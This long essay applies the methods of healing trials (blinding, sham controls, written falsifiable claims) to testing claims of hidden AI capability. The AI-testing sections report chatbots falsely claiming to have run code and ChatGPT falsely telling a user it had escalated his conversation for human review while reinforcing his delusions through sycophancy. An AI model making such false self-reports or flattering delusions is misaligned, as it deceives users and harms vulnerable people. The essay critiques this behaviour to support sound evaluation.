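# Testing AI Claims of Hidden Capability with the Methods of Placebo-Controlled Healing Trials

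## Healing trials, expectation and AI claims of hidden capability

In Therapeutic Touch, Reiki and distant healing, a healer tries to sense or improve another person's condition through an energy or intention that scientists have not detected. Researchers have tested all three in controlled trials. Patients who expect to feel better often report feeling better, whether or not the healer has done anything, so the trials rely mainly on sham healers, random assignment and blinding to separate any effect of the healer from the effect of expectation.

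Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Chatbots, their users and the companies that build them sometimes claim a hidden capability, an ability that ordinary use and standard tests have not shown. Some of these claims are false but very convincing. Others could be true, because AI systems keep gaining abilities, so dismissing them all is no safer than believing them all. The claims need testing, and healing researchers have long experience of testing claims made by persuasive people.

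### What the healers claim

Dolores Krieger, a nursing professor at New York University, developed Therapeutic Touch in the early 1970s. Its practitioners hold that a "human energy field" extends beyond the skin and that they can feel and adjust it with their hands. *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch*, a critical 1998 paper by Rosa, Rosa and colleagues, divides a session into three steps. The practitioner first "centers", which resembles meditating on the wish to help. The practitioner then sweeps their hands from the patient's head to the feet, 5 to 10 centimeters above the body, paying attention to changes in sensation. Finally, the practitioner uses their hands to "repattern" the field by clearing congestion and replenishing depleted areas. Nearly all practitioners had by then stopped touching the patient, despite the name.

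Reiki practitioners place their hands lightly on the body or just above it, aiming to direct energy that helps the person heal, according to *Reiki*, a fact sheet from the US government's National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH). The center concludes that research has not clearly shown Reiki to work for any health purpose, and that there is no scientific evidence that such an energy field exists.

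Distant healing is a broader label for any attempt to heal by intention, prayer or "energy" without physical contact, often from far away. Proponents hold that the recipient need not know about the healing, and *The effect of spiritual healing on in vitro tumour cell proliferation* reports that they extend the claim to animals, plants and single cells. The researchers in that study tested the claim on cells in a laboratory and found no effect.

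Healers claim both to cure patients and to sense something. Evidence for a cure has to come from a patient, whose hopes can influence it, but a test of sensing doesn't depend on the patient's hopes. Rosa and colleagues tested sensing alone, with 21 practitioners who picked the correct hand in 44% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The distinction matters for AI because most claims of hidden capability there look more like the claim to sense than the claim to cure.

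Krieger also argued that a patient's faith makes no significant difference to the healing. If that is right, real healing should work better than a good imitation even among patients who believe in both equally, which a sham-controlled trial can test.

### How a sham-controlled trial works

A Reiki trial in a chemotherapy clinic is a good example because its design is simple. Catlin and Taylor-Ford (2011), in *Investigation of Standard Care Versus Sham Reiki Placebo Versus Actual Reiki Therapy*, enrolled 189 patients in northern California in three groups of 63. Patients in standard care sat in a lounge chair while they received their intravenous drugs, perhaps with a book. Patients in the Reiki group also had a 20-minute session with an oncology nurse who was a certified Reiki master.

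The remaining patients had 20 minutes of sham Reiki. A sham is a control condition that looks like the real treatment but lacks its supposedly active ingredient. Another oncology nurse, who resembled the Reiki master, went through the same hand positions. The researchers chose her partly because she did not believe in energy healing. In case she could transmit energy anyway, they asked her to do math problems or compose a shopping list in her head.

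Random assignment lets chance decide who gets which condition, so that sicker or more hopeful patients do not collect in one group. The clinic was too small and busy to offer several therapies at once, so Catlin and Taylor-Ford used a random number table to assign a therapy to each day, and patients received that day's therapy. Blinding keeps people from knowing which condition is the real one. Neither the patients nor the clinic's own nurses knew whether the visiting nurse was the Reiki master or the stand-in.

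Researchers use blinding to control for expectancy, a belief about what will happen that can change the outcome or how someone reports or scores it. A patient who knows she is getting the fake treatment may decide she feels no better. If she cannot tell which treatment she is getting, her expectancy should be about the same in either group, so its effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups.

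Patients who had Reiki and patients who had the sham both reported significantly more comfort and well-being afterward, while those in standard care did not change. Catlin and Taylor-Ford concluded that a nurse's one-to-one attention had caused the improvement, with or without a healing energy field.

Some of the improvement in the sham group may have been a placebo response, which is a change in a patient caused by believing in or expecting a treatment, not by its specific action. But these patients also got company, a private area and 20 minutes of touch, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these from those of belief and expectation. *Does Reiki Benefit Mental Health Symptoms Above Placebo?*, a review of sham-controlled Reiki trials, also notes that touch may have benefits of its own, in which case a hands-on sham is not inert.

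Patients also improve for reasons unrelated to any treatment, real or sham. *Prayer and healing*, a medical review, lists several, including the natural course of an illness and regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. Researchers therefore need an untreated group to measure a placebo response. In *Spiritual Healing in the Treatment of Rheumatoid Arthritis*, Bliddal, Christensen and colleagues (2014) randomized 96 women to a professional healer, a sham healer or no healing. The women in both healing groups wore blindfolds and hearing protectors and lay behind a screen. At the end, the untreated group had apparently done better than the sham group, so the trial showed no placebo response.

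The blinding in the Reiki trial was weaker than its "double-blind" label suggests. PEDro, a database that rates the quality of trials, gave Catlin and Taylor-Ford 2 points out of 10 and no credit for blinding patients, therapists or assessors. That is harsh on the comparison of Reiki with sham, where patients didn't know which they were getting, but otherwise fair. The two nurses knew whether they were giving Reiki or sham, patients left alone in a lounge chair knew they were getting neither, and the results came from questionnaires the patients filled in themselves. Staff could also tell whether it was a standard-care day or a hands-on day before they asked anyone to join.

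### Who makes the claim about an AI system

In healing trials, the claimant (whoever asserts the ability) is usually the healer. With AI, the claimant can be the system, its user or its developer, and there is a different reason to doubt each.

Some claims of hidden capability come from the AI system itself. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that OpenAI's model o3 had claimed to have run code on a laptop, though a language model has no laptop. Halstead and Westover documented related behavior in a smaller model, o3-mini, which sometimes claimed to have done tasks beyond its ability, such as working through a piece of code exactly as written. Newer models do not necessarily make fewer false claims. In its published evaluation of o3, OpenAI found that on questions about people the model made more claims overall than its predecessor, o1, and so produced more accurate claims and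 more invented ones.

A more disturbing example is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours in 2025 talking to ChatGPT. Once Brooks realized that the chatbot had been feeding a delusion, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for human review and had already submitted several critical flags. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, interviewed Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and later read the whole exchange. Adler knew how the systems worked and understood that ChatGPT had no such ability. OpenAI had not added it since he left, but the replies were so adamant that he began to wonder whether it had, and he wrote to the company to ask.

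Adler's doubt was reasonable, because companies add features and a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. Information from outside the conversation settled the matter, which further questioning of ChatGPT could not have done.

Users may claim that a chatbot has hidden capabilities when they believe that a prompt, or their relationship with it, has unlocked something in it. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a July 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual signs. The chatbot picks a name ("Nova" is common), expresses gratitude for its new identity, and tells the user they are among the first to understand it. The post quotes someone who had a psychotic episode after adopting the working premise that a chatbot was conscious. That person recognized only in hindsight that they had asked leading questions and got leading answers.

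*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a companion post published two months later, is about people who think they have made a discovery with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. Their supposed breakthroughs tend to be in physics, mathematics, AI and consciousness. The model's replies often include assurances that the person's own skepticism is a sign that the breakthrough is valid.

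Michigan Public (2026) reported that when ChatGPT announced a new mathematical framework, Brooks objected that he had not finished high school. ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective, and he was soon led to believe that his mathematics could break encryption. An objection doesn't test a claim if the chatbot can turn it into support, a move that healers' clients will recognize. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reported that Brooks has since sued OpenAI.

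The underlying tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, is for a language model to agree with what its user seems to believe or want. Its strength varies between models. In a later test at City University of New York and King's College London, covered in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model pushed back. Yet Gemini helped Brooks out of his delusion, according to the New York Times account that Nolan relays. One plausible explanation is that Gemini's conversation with Brooks didn't have weeks of enthusiasm for his theory behind it. The check that eggsyntax recommends also relies on a fresh conversation. The user takes the idea to a model that has never discussed it, with memory switched off, and doesn't reveal whose idea it is. Before seeing the answer,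 the user also decides how much weight it will carry.

Developers and vendors also make claims, often about abilities that outsiders cannot check. When OpenAI released o3, its president Greg Brockman posted that "top scientists" had told the company its new models "produce useful novel ideas" (reproduced in thezvi's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*). The claim may well have been right, but readers of the post could not tell who the scientists were, what the ideas were, or how many useless ideas the scientists had discarded to get them.

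A developer knows far more about its system than anyone else does, and has more to gain from a good impression. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's complaint that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them, though OpenAI itself published the unflattering figures on o3's invented answers. Outsiders often have only the developer's word to rely on, as Adler did when learning that ChatGPT could not escalate a conversation.

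### Why a fluent self-description is weak evidence

When a person describes a skill in convincing detail, listeners usually believe the person has it, because such detail is hard to fake without experience. A language model can easily produce the detail without the skill, because developers first train it to predict text that includes countless descriptions of people running programs, filing reports and having awakenings. They then adjust it, partly by having people rate its replies, so that it responds in ways people like. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* gives a best guess at why chatbots announce an awakening: the model infers from small cues what kind of conversation the user wants and supplies it, probably with no intent to deceive.

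The strength of a model's claim to have an ability, like that of any evidence, depends on a ratio. This is the chance that the model would make the claim if it had the ability, divided by the chance that it would make the claim if it didn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after hearing the claim. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator (anyone, human or AI, who prompts, observes or scores the thing under test) starts out thinking that an ability has a 1% chance of being real. If the model would claim the ability 95% of the time when it was real and 80% of the time when it was not, the ratio is about 1.2, and the claim should raise the evaluator's estimate from 1% to about 1.2%.

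Leading questions make this worse by raising the chance that a model without the ability will claim to have it, which moves the ratio toward 1. A claim is therefore weakest as evidence in long, intimate conversations, where it sounds most impressive. Denials are weak evidence too, because a developer can train a model to disclaim an ability as easily as to assert one.

An evaluator can judge whether a model has an ability by looking at the result, without knowing why it made a false claim. The reason does matter a lot for judging whether the model is honest. Halstead and Westover note that in models that do not write out their reasoning, it can be hard to tell hallucination from sycophancy or deliberate deception, and they argue that o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes shows intent. Healers' claims can also be tested without settling whether they are sincere. Practitioners of Therapeutic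 Touch, who describe the energy field as tingling, spongy or tactile as taffy, can be sincere and still be wrong about what they feel.

### Claims with no agreed test

Some claims can be checked against something outside the conversation. If ChatGPT has escalated a chat, OpenAI will have a record of it. If Brooks's mathematics breaks encryption, it should decrypt a message that someone else encrypted.

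Consciousness is different, because researchers have no agreed theory of it and so no agreed test. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* drew a sharp objection on this point from a commenter at AE Studio, a company that studies the question. The commenter reported unpublished experiments on internal model features that researchers associate with deception. Suppressing those features made models affirm that they had subjective experience, and activating them made models deny it. The commenter took this as a reason for humility about what is happening in such conversations. The result is intriguing if it holds up, but it concerns what changes a model's reports about experience. Inferring experience from those reports still requires a theory that nobody has.

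The post's author replied that AIs may be conscious, but that whatever consciousness a chatbot has is probably the same when a user "awakens" it as when it helps with geometry homework. A user who says that a prompt has made a chatbot conscious, and that it now solves problems it could not solve before, is making two claims that are worth separating. The first has no agreed test, but anyone can quickly test the second. Likewise, nobody can test the metaphysics of universal life energy behind Therapeutic Touch, but a simple experiment can show whether a nurse can feel a hand she cannot see.

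For claims that do have a test, the healing trials offer useful precautions, though researchers designed many of them around a patient. An arthritis patient may report less pain because she expects to, but hoping that a program ran does not make it run. In an AI test, much of the expectancy belongs to the evaluator, who chooses the prompts, decides when to stop and scores the answers. Healing researchers also know this problem, and Bliddal and colleagues hold that a trial must blind the observer as well as the patient. But they have not had to deal with a subject like a chatbot, whose answers can repeat the hopes implied by the evaluator's wording. It is therefore an open question how much of their method still works when the expectation belongs to the evaluator rather than the patient.

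## Stating the claim so that it can fail

A claim that a treatment "helps people heal" is very hard to refute, because patients who improve count in its favor and those who don't might have done worse without it. In 1996 Emily Rosa, a nine-year-old in Colorado, avoided this problem in a science-fair project on Therapeutic Touch. She tested whether practitioners could feel a hand they couldn't see, rather than whether they could treat illness.

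The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published the results in April 1998, when Rosa was eleven. Her co-authors were her mother, Linda Rosa, a nurse and longtime critic of the practice; Larry Sarner, who did the statistics; and Stephen Barrett, a doctor from the anti-quackery group Quackwatch.

### Why sensing was the ability to test

Rosa and colleagues reasoned that practitioners who adjust an energy field by hand must first be able to feel it. Otherwise they can't know where the field is congested or whether they have cleared it.

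Sarner set out the logic more formally in a 1998 article that the Skeptics Society (2010) later republished. He argued that the practice rests on five postulates, including that the field exists, that practitioners can perceive it and that they can use it with their hands to change a patient's health. The practice needs all five, so refuting any one is enough to refute it. Skeptics had mostly attacked the existence of the field, which is close to impossible to disprove, while proponents had mostly cited clinical studies with mixed results. Whether practitioners can perceive the field was much easier to test than its existence or its effect on health.

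Apparently nobody had tested whether a Therapeutic Touch practitioner could detect a field. Rosa and colleagues collected 853 reports that dealt with or mentioned the practice and found no such test. A University of Colorado panel that reviewed the practice in 1994 said that no one had "even any ideas about how such research might be conducted".

### The screen, the towel and the coin

Linda Rosa and Sarner found 25 practitioners in northeastern Colorado, and 21 took part. The participants had between 1 and 27 years of experience and included nine nurses and seven massage therapists. All said beforehand that they could use Therapeutic Touch to significant benefit. Each described what the field felt like, and all but one expressed high confidence.

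The practitioner sat at a tall cardboard screen, reached through holes at its base, and rested both hands palms up on a flat surface, about a foot apart. A towel over the arms prevented peeking. Emily Rosa flipped a coin to choose one of the practitioner's hands, held her own right hand 8 to 10 centimeters above it and said "Okay". The practitioner then said which hand hers was over. Practitioners could prepare however they liked before each set of ten trials and take as long as they wanted over each answer.

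In the first series, 15 practitioners got 70 of 150 trials right, or 47%. One reached the preset pass mark of 8 out of 10 but scored only 6 on a retest. A second series, filmed by a television crew in 1997, tested 13 practitioners, including 7 from the first. They got 53 of 130 right, or 41%. Across both series, practitioners got 123 of 280 right, or 44%.

### The explanations that came afterward

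Rosa and her family discussed the scores with each practitioner after the first series. Rosa and colleagues list five explanations the practitioners gave for failing, with replies.

1. Rosa's hand had left a "memory" behind, which made later trials harder. But the practitioners had done no better on their first trials, with 7 right and 8 wrong.
2. The left hand receives energy and the right hand transmits it, so a field over the right hand is harder to feel. The practitioners did score worse on the right, with 27 correct out of 72. The published figures imply 43 out of 78 on the left. But they also imply that practitioners simply tended to answer "left", and did so slightly more often when Rosa's hand was over their right.
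3. Rosa should have let them feel her field before the trials began.
4. Rosa should have centered herself or tried to send energy. But she was standing in for the patient, and advocates of the practice cite experiments on infants and barley seeds, which make no such effort.
5. Their hands became too hot to sense anything after a few trials. But a normal session lasts 20 to 30 minutes, longer than any set of trials took, and nobody made this complaint until they knew their score.

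The third explanation was the most useful because the team could change the procedure to address it. In the second series, Rosa let each practitioner feel her field first and choose which hand Rosa would use. Seven chose the left and six the right, and they scored no better. They then gave new explanations. One blamed the towel, another said her hands had been too dry, and several blamed the television crew.

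Any of these explanations might have been true. A practitioner who believes that only the left hand receives energy can ask for a test that uses only the left hand. But the explanation is a new claim, so it needs a new set of trials and doesn't change the results of the old ones.

### Objections to the experiment

Cynthia Hutchison, research coordinator of Healing Touch International, which promotes a variant of the practice, wrote an official response to the study. Science-Based Medicine's *Quackery is quackery, even if it seems harmless*, a hostile commentary, quotes it at length. Hutchison called the study a "parlor game" in which nobody was trying to heal anyone. She wrote that sensing a field is "simply not a requirement of a TT practitioner" and that compassion and the intention to help matter far more.

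Sarner replied that advocates had treated sensing as indispensable for 25 years, until this experiment. Some still do. *Therapeutic Touch Redux*, an essay in Skeptic magazine about twenty years later, describes a conversation with a nursing researcher who wanted to study patients' "energy balance". When asked how she would measure it, she said that trained practitioners know a disrupted field when they feel it. Her consultant suggested that two practitioners rate each patient independently, without knowing whether the patient had already had the scan under study. The researcher balked at the time and effort that would take.

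Hutchison is right, though, that Rosa's experiment doesn't test the claim to heal by compassion and intention alone, without sensing anything. That claim needs a clinical trial with sham healers. Rosa and colleagues concluded that further professional use of Therapeutic Touch was unjustified, but they relied on the lack of good clinical evidence as well as on their own result. According to Relias Media's *Study by Nine-Year-Old Debunks Therapeutic Touch, Stirs Controversy*, JAMA's editor, George Lundberg, also put the burden of proof on proponents, urging patients not to pay for the procedure until further experiments showed an actual effect.

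Hutchison also suggested that Emily, who grew up in a household of skeptics, had blocked her own field with her thoughts. This conflicts with Krieger's view that a patient's faith makes little difference. It is also hard to reconcile with the second series, in which the practitioners felt her hands first. Sarner asked why, if they had felt nothing then, they didn't say so.

A more serious complaint is that Emily knew the right answer on every trial. Sarner's defense was that the answers were "left" or "right", so Emily's bias could not affect the scoring. That is true, but she could still have given the answer away by a movement or a change of voice. An accidental clue would normally have raised the scores, however, and the practitioners did no better than chance. Someone could argue that she steered them toward the wrong hand, since 44% is a little low, but guessing alone produces a total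 at least that far from half, in either direction, about one time in 20.

Krieger objected that the 21 practitioners were too few and unrepresentative. Sarner answered that no certification existed, so the team had to take people's word that they had the ability. The objection would have been much stronger before the test, when Krieger could have said who was qualified.

### Could warmth give the hand away?

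A success would have been harder to interpret than the failure, because people can detect a nearby hand in ordinary ways. In *Interpersonal Hand-Energy Registration*, Schwartz, Russek and Beltran (1995) tested 61 blindfolded volunteers who were not selected for healing ability. An experimenter held a hand 3 to 4 inches above one of the volunteer's hands, about as close as in Rosa's experiment. Over 24 trials each, the volunteers identified the correct hand 66% of the time on average.

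Schwartz and colleagues saw this as support for some of Therapeutic Touch's claims. They also acknowledged that warmth, tiny air movements or sounds might explain it, and suggested placing glass above the volunteers' hands to reduce the heat. In 1999 Long, Bernhardt and a colleague tested whether ordinary cues could explain the result. They found that people could locate a hand more often than expected by chance, but that their accuracy fell to chance when material blocked the heat. Body heat is therefore the most likely explanation.

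Rosa's practitioners probably did no better than chance because the towel kept the warmth out. Her team had tried the apparatus on seven people with no training in Therapeutic Touch and concluded that it let no such cues through. A believer could reply that the towel also blocked the energy field. But Krieger, the founder of the practice, had not considered clothes and other materials between practitioner and patient to be significant, so her own account rules out that reply.

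If the practitioners had scored 66%, they would have matched Schwartz's untrained volunteers. To claim a special ability, they would have had to beat untrained people in the same setup, which is harder than beating chance.

### Writing the claim down

Sarner says that all of Rosa's practitioners agreed to the procedure and that none foresaw a problem with it. But they could still argue afterward about what failure meant. A written claim should settle that beforehand by stating the ability, the conditions it requires, the comparison, the result that would refute it and the excuses the claimant gives up.

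For an AI system, the claimed ability should be something that observers can see it do or fail to do. "It has awakened" describes nothing observable, and "it improves itself" is too vague to test on its own. But a chatbot that improves itself must at some point get better at some task, just as a practitioner who adjusts a patient's energy field must be able to feel that field. The test can measure whether the chatbot's performance on that task improves.

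The conditions include the exact version of the model, the prompt, any tools and whether the chatbot can remember earlier conversations. They matter more here than in healing trials because a chatbot's answers depend on how someone words the question. A claimant who says that a skeptical tester blocked the ability could therefore be right, though the excuse is empty if no result could count against it. The simplest remedy is to have the claimant write the prompt before seeing any test items. The tester can then paste it in unchanged, whatever the tester believes.

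An unblinded trial run helps to deal with other excuses. *"Therapeutic Touch" Fails* (1998), a press release reproduced by the Italian skeptics' group CICAP, describes Robert Glickman and Ed Gracely's test of one practitioner, who said she could tell the field of a painful limb from that of a healthy one. She agreed to the method beforehand. When she knew which of two people had the painful wrist, she identified them correctly, but when the researchers hid the two people's identities, she scored at chance. Since she had managed the task unblinded, she could hardly blame the room or the procedure. Glickman and Gracely added that one negative test doesn't show that no other practitioner can do it.

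By 1998, the James Randi Educational Foundation was offering more than $1.1 million to anyone who could detect a human energy field under conditions like Rosa's. Only one person had tried, and she failed. Hutchison said the offer felt like a bribe and proposed a similar one in which both parties would agree on the method and any winnings would go to an organization. Agreeing on the method is a good idea even without a prize. When the claim is about an AI, the agreement has to come from the user or developer who defends the claim, because a chatbot can agree to any protocol and then produce a fluent excuse after failing the test.

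### A chatbot and a string-reversal test

In 2025 a programmer who had read LessWrong for about 15 years asked its members for help testing a chatbot. With the programmer's prompt, it seemed to catch its own mistakes, improve itself and report experiences. The programmer suspected that it was conscious, but also wrote that it was "probably just a stochastic parrot". The programmer asked which tests to run and what results would change people's minds. Asking people these questions was right, and much better than asking the chatbot.

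The claim kept changing. At one point the user wrote that AI "passes every text-based test of intelligence we have". A commenter answered that it would lose to a strong chess engine and couldn't solve famous open problems in mathematics. The user reasonably replied that most humans couldn't solve those problems either. The user's narrower claim was that this AI could pass any text-based test that a six-year-old could.

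The commenter then offered a test at about that level. The chatbot had to reverse the word "mississipi", replace every "i" with an "e" and reverse the result again. The commenter had already seen a model fail on the same task with "Soviet Union".

The user welcomed the test and admitted that success on one model did not seem to carry over to others. The user reported that an ordinary model made mistakes but didn't need many hints to fix them. With the user's own prompting, a model pointed out that the two reversals cancel, so it only had to swap the letters. It answered "messessepe" and "Soveet Uneon", both correct.

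The shortcut is clever, but it meant the model never had to reverse anything, which is a flaw in the test and not the user's fault. The bigger problem is that the user had chosen the model with the best results and then counted success after coaching. The user later described spending a couple of weeks teaching a model the task, and argued that a six-year-old would need teaching too and that general intelligence is the ability to learn.

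That view is reasonable, but it is a different claim from the one the commenter was testing. It also needs care, because a person who gives hints until the answer is right supplies some of the answer. Rosa gave her practitioners a fair chance to learn by letting them feel her hand first. If she had told them to try again after every mistake, they would have scored 100%, because there were only two hands to choose from.

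The user's claim can still be tested if the lesson comes before the test and the hints stop when the test begins. Here is how the claim might be written, next to Rosa's second series.

| Part of the claim | Rosa's second series | The coached chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Say which of your hands is under an unseen hand | Reverse a new string and change one letter, after a fixed lesson |
| Conditions | Time to prepare, no time limit, a chance to feel the hand first | A named model version, a fresh conversation, the user's prompt and no tool for running code |
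| Comparison | Guessing | The same model with the same lesson but without the user's prompt |
| Refuting result | An average no better than guessing | The prompted version does not beat the plain one by an agreed margin |
| Excuses given up | "I couldn't feel the hand first" | "It needed another hint", "that was the wrong model", "the tester was too skeptical" |

The single reversal removes the shortcut. The user had kept the prompt private because they feared it was dangerous. They wouldn't have to publish it, since one trusted tester could run both versions.

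The comparison with the plain model matters most. Many newer models may get every string right without the prompt, in which case the ability is real but the prompt did not produce it. The tester should therefore try tasks on the plain model first and choose ones that it sometimes fails. The commenter expected that anyone who looked for more than five minutes would find such tasks.

Even if the prompted version clearly scored higher, that would show only that the prompt helps. If the chatbot improves itself, as claimed, its scores should keep rising from one session to the next, on new strings and with no further lessons, but the commenter predicted that they wouldn't.

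## What expectation does to patients, and how trials measure it

Healing researchers need to know how much expectation can do by itself before they credit a healer with anything.

### The symptom and the report of it

Suppose a woman with a bad knee believes that a healer is working on her, and her pain score falls from 60 to 50 on a 100-point scale. Her knee may really hurt less, because expecting relief seems to make the body release endorphins, its own painkillers. Or it may hurt as much as before, and she gives a lower number because the healer was kind and she would feel rude saying nothing had happened. Researchers call this second possibility response bias, and they can't tell it apart from real relief by looking at her questionnaire answers alone.

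A patient's expectation can also change what she does. If she knows that she is getting no treatment, she may take extra painkillers or drop out of the trial. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2010), in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, suggest that some of these distortions cancel out. Patients who report improvement out of politeness make a placebo look stronger than it is, while extra painkillers in the untreated group make it look weaker.

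The knee might also have improved on its own. In *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) used trials with an untreated group to measure how much of the change after a treatment is spontaneous.

### How large the placebo response is

Henry Beecher's 1955 paper *The Powerful Placebo* helped convince many doctors that placebos were powerful. Beecher looked at how much patients improved after taking a placebo, so he counted every recovery that would have happened anyway as an effect of the placebo. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche instead collected trials in which patients were randomly assigned to a placebo or to no treatment. They found usable results in 202 trials, covering 60 conditions.

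When patients reported their own outcomes, those on placebo did 0.26 standard deviations better than untreated patients. When someone else observed the outcome, the difference was 0.13. A standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores spread, and it was about 24 mm on the 100 mm line that patients often mark to show their pain.

This fits the idea that part of the placebo response is only a change in reporting, but the evidence is thin. The gap between the two figures was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the figures come largely from different trials of different illnesses. In trials that counted how many patients got better, the effect was the same whoever reported it. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche judged the risk of bias to be low in only 16 of the 202 trials.

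Some observed outcomes depend on the patient's effort, such as how hard someone with asthma can blow into a tube. For these, the placebo effect was 0.26, the same as for patients' own reports. For outcomes that don't depend on the patient's cooperation, such as a doctor's assessment of swelling, it was 0.12 and could have been zero. On laboratory tests such as blood sugar, patients on placebo did slightly worse than untreated ones. So even an objective measurement can reflect how hard the patient tried. This matters for AI tests, where a program may grade the model's answers while a hopeful or doubtful person writes the prompts.

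The placebo effect on pain varied widely, even among trials with a low risk of bias. In four German acupuncture trials, fake acupuncture reduced pain by about 16 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, roughly three-quarters of the effect of anti-inflammatory drugs on arthritis pain. In the three other trials, placebos reduced pain by 3 mm, and patients hardly notice a reduction of less than 10 mm.

One difference was that the German researchers had not told patients that either kind of acupuncture might be fake. Across all conditions, the placebo effect averaged 0.39 standard deviations in trials where researchers hid the possibility of a placebo and 0.19 in the rest. Physical placebos, such as fake acupuncture or a machine with the current off, also had larger effects than placebo pills (0.31 against 0.10). A healer's session is more like a physical placebo than a pill, so a trial of healing may have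 an unusually large placebo response to control for.

### Patients who know and patients who don't

Comparing a placebo with no treatment mixes the effects of expectation and attention, as in the Reiki trial. To separate the two more cleanly, Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues collected trials that had in effect tested the same treatment twice, once on patients who knew what they were getting and once on patients who didn't (*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, 2014).

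Across 12 trials with 3,869 patients, treatments looked better by an average of 0.56 standard deviations when patients knew which treatment they were getting. A bias of that size would make a treatment with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers usually call medium-sized, look more than twice as effective as it is.

The cleaner comparison still has a problem, because ten of the 12 trials were acupuncture trials with only three groups: real acupuncture, fake acupuncture that patients took for real, and no acupuncture. The blinded estimate is real minus fake, and the unblinded estimate is real minus none. The difference between them is therefore fake minus none, which is the placebo effect that the 2010 review had already measured. The ten trials also include the same four German trials, so anyone who cites both reviews as independent evidence is counting some patients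 twice.

Only two of the trials, one of the herb echinacea for colds and one of distant healing, had the full four groups. Their combined estimate of the exaggeration was 0.17 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.41. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that these patients may not have expected much, because they had little contact with anyone treating them and earlier echinacea trials had been disappointing.

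Their review also has some evidence that knowing which group they are in affects what patients report more than it affects their bodies. In one acupuncture trial, blinded observers timed how quickly 560 people with arthritic knees could get up and walk. Patients' knowledge made almost no difference to the times (0.02 standard deviations), even though the times depend partly on effort. But patients who knew they were in the control group were 79% more likely to drop out.

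The main evidence on the other side comes from a much larger study. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, 2020) drew on 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials and found no evidence that failing to blind patients exaggerates results on average. For patient-reported outcomes, the ratio between unblinded and blinded results was 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34), where a ratio below 1 means that unblinded trials show more favourable results.

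That interval is wide enough to allow for a real bias. By the usual conversion, the 0.17 from the two four-group trials corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, which is well inside the interval, but the 0.56 from the whole set corresponds to about 0.36, which is outside it. Moustgaard compared different trials with each other, and trials that blind their patients may differ from the rest in other ways. Even so, it seems unwise to apply the acupuncture figure to medicine in general. Distant healing involves no needles and often no meeting between healer and patient, so it may be closer to echinacea than to acupuncture.

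### Healing and knowledge in four groups

*Effectiveness of Distant Healing for Patients with Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Walach, Bösch and colleagues, 2008) reports on EUHEALS, the distant-healing trial with four groups. The researchers randomized patients in Germany and Austria and analyzed 409 of them. Half were to receive healing immediately and half after six months. Within each half, the researchers told some patients which group they were in and did not tell the others. This is a factorial design, meaning that it varies two things independently.

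Distant healing suits the design very well. The healers worked from a name, a photograph and a diagnosis, so patients could be treated without noticing, and the researchers didn't need to use a sham healer or lie to patients. They recruited 462 healers from 21 European countries and assigned three to each patient. If a healer lived within 100 km of the patient, another healer took over, to keep healer and patient from meeting by accident. Healers used their usual methods, including prayer and imagining the transmission of light, and their sessions lasted about 20 minutes on average.

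Patients filled in a standard health questionnaire at the start and after six months. On its physical scale, the general population averages 50, and these patients began at about 32. The table below shows the average number of points each group gained.

| | Healing now | Healing later | Now minus later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient knew | 3.04 (102 patients) | 0.75 (108 patients) | 2.29 |
| Patient did not know | 3.66 (105 patients) | 3.29 (94 patients) | 0.37 |
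| Knew minus did not know | −0.62 | −2.54 | |

The second row isolates the effect of healing, because both groups were blinded. Healing added 0.37 points, which is almost nothing. The first row combines the effect of healing with the effect of patients knowing whether they received it. A trial with only the two groups in that row would have found healers ahead by 2.29 points and might have reported a success.

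Everyone in a column got the same treatment, so differences within a column reflect what patients knew. Among patients who received healing, those who knew it did no better than those who knew only that they might be receiving it. Among patients who were waiting, those who knew it did 2.54 points worse than those who didn't.

But knowing their group should raise the hopes of patients who receive healing and lower the hopes of those who wait, so averaging the two columns partly cancels out the effect of expectation. A better measure is the difference between the rows, which statisticians call the interaction. It is 2.29 minus 0.37, or 1.92 points, and shows how much larger the apparent effect of healing is when patients know about it.

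### What EUHEALS found

Neither healing nor knowledge had a detectable effect on mental health, which Walach and colleagues had chosen as their main outcome. Their adjusted analysis estimated that healing improved physical health by 1.11 points, which was not significant (p = 0.11). That estimate averages the two rows, so some of it may also be due to expectation.

Knowing their assignment had a significant average effect of −1.54 points on patients' physical health (p = 0.027). No group's physical score fell, although the abstract says that unblinded patients "became worse during the trial". The patients who knew they were waiting gained less than everyone else. The interaction, which is the better test of expectation, was not significant (p = 0.32). Physical health was also a secondary outcome, and its p-value of 0.027 would have narrowly missed significance if the researchers had divided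 the usual 0.05 threshold between their two outcomes.

Walach and colleagues think hope raised scores in the three groups that were getting healing or thought they might be. Disappointment could equally have lowered scores in the fourth, or those patients could have seen no reason to report cheerfully on six months of waiting. Physical scores rose by another 2 to 3 points in every group during the follow-up, including the groups whose healing had finished, so some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the trial.

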